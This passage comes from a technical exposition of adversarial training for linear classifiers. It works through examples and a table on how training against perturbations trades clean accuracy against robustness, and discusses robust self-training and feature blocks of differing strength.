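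In a three-coordinate example, let the target weights be $(0,1,1)$ and the only training input be $(0,0,1)$, with label 1. The shortest weight vector that fits this input is $(0,0,1)$. If we add the input $(1,1,0)$, which also has a target score of 1, the shortest weight vector that fits both is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1)$.

The second weight has moved closer to its true value, but the first has moved further away. If the inputs vary much more along the first coordinate, the average squared error increases. With variances of 10 and 1 along the first two coordinates, it rises from 1 to 2.75. The reach of a consistent $\ell_2$ attack still falls by 13%, so training on the perturbation improves robustness but reduces accuracy.

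The clean error rises only if the first variance is more than three times the second. With equal variances, no addition of this kind can raise it, because each correct equation either brings the shortest solution closer to the target weights or leaves it unchanged. The result therefore doesn't contradict the calculations for isotropic inputs.

Raghunathan and colleagues also proposed a remedy, robust self-training, which uses unlabelled inputs. Among the weights that fit all of the labelled examples, it picks those whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to those of the original model. In the example, these weights are $(0.09,\,0.91,\,1)$. On the unlabelled inputs, changing the first weight alters the predictions more than changing the second, so the method mostly changes the second. The squared error falls to 0.09, below the original value of 1.

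### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Clarysse and colleagues (2022) report that adversarial training can increase the error it is meant to reduce, especially when training data is scarce. The perturbations they study point along the signal, so they can preserve the label but are never consistent attacks.

The averaging rule shows how this can happen. Suppose that one coordinate equals $2y$ and so reveals the label, while $d$ other coordinates contain independent noise of variance 1. The attacker can reduce the size of the first coordinate by up to 1, which never changes its sign. Ordinary training on $n$ examples gives the first coordinate a weight of $2n$, and adversarial training lowers this weight to $n$. The noise coordinates keep their weights, whose combined length is about $\sqrt{nd}$, because the attack cannot change those coordinates.

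| Examples per dimension | Training | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Ordinary | 2.3% | 16% |
| 0.25 | Adversarial | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | Ordinary | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 4 | Adversarial | practically 0% | 2.3% |

Adversarial training masks half of the signal that the learner has to separate from noise. The harm is severe with little data but becomes small with more data, as the noise averages out. In this example, adversarial training doesn't help at any sample size, because the linear loss responds equally to every training example. Clarysse and colleagues find that it does help once there is enough data.

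The sparse target in the earlier table gave the opposite result because its attacker could change every coordinate. Training against that attacker shrank the weights on both signal and noise, and most of the noise weights were small enough to reach zero. The effect of adversarial training therefore depends on whether the attack used in training can also change the noise coordinates.

### Features that differ in strength

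Real inputs usually mix features of both kinds. Tanner and colleagues, who consider only unrestricted attacks, model this by dividing the coordinates into blocks. Each block has its own variance, importance for the target, exposure to attack and level of protection in training. They measure a block's usefulness by the average product of the label and the block's contribution to the target's score, and its robustness by the same average after the worst perturbation.

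As noted earlier, better alignment lowers the clean error but raises the boundary error. This trade-off doesn't by itself mean that accuracy and robustness conflict. With a single block and an attack that treats all directions alike, the clean error falls by more than the boundary error rises, so their sum, the robust error, also falls. Accuracy and robustness do conflict when the blocks differ, because the learner can then reduce the attacker's reach by relying less on features that help with prediction but are easy to attack.

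One study compared three defences on data with two equally useful blocks of features, one robust and one not. One defence protected mainly the robust block, another mainly the non-robust block, and the third both equally. Even with abundant data, the three led to different errors. As training protected the non-robust block more, the clean error rose and the boundary error fell, while the robust error could rise or fall.

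They also give a condition for when trading accuracy for a smaller boundary error lowers the robust error, and remark that it always holds for a small enough attack budget. That can't be right if the training budget stays fixed, because as the test budget goes to zero, the robust error approaches the clean error, which this defence raises. The trade can lower the robust error only if the attack is strong enough for the reduction in boundary error to outweigh the lost accuracy.

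Equal protection performed well overall. It already affects the non-robust features most, because the same perturbation is larger relative to a feature with a small variance. Both equal protection and protection in inverse proportion to the variance were effective in experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs and Fashion-MNIST clothing images.

The direction of the attack made the clearest difference to how well adversarial training worked. When the attack was strongest in directions that were on average orthogonal to the target weights, enough adversarial training removed the boundary error, so the robust error equaled the clean error. When the attack was strongest along the target weights, the training budget needed tuning, because past a certain point the loss in accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness.

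Attacks of the first kind are close to consistent attacks, although Tanner and colleagues did not require them to leave the target's score unchanged. The target has almost no weight in the directions these attacks use, so a learner can ignore those directions without losing useful information. This works only if the attack favours a limited set of directions that training can identify. An attacker who can move equally far in every direction exploits whatever part of the trained classifier is misaligned with the target. With equal variances, training cannot identify that part in advance, and only better alignment reduces it.
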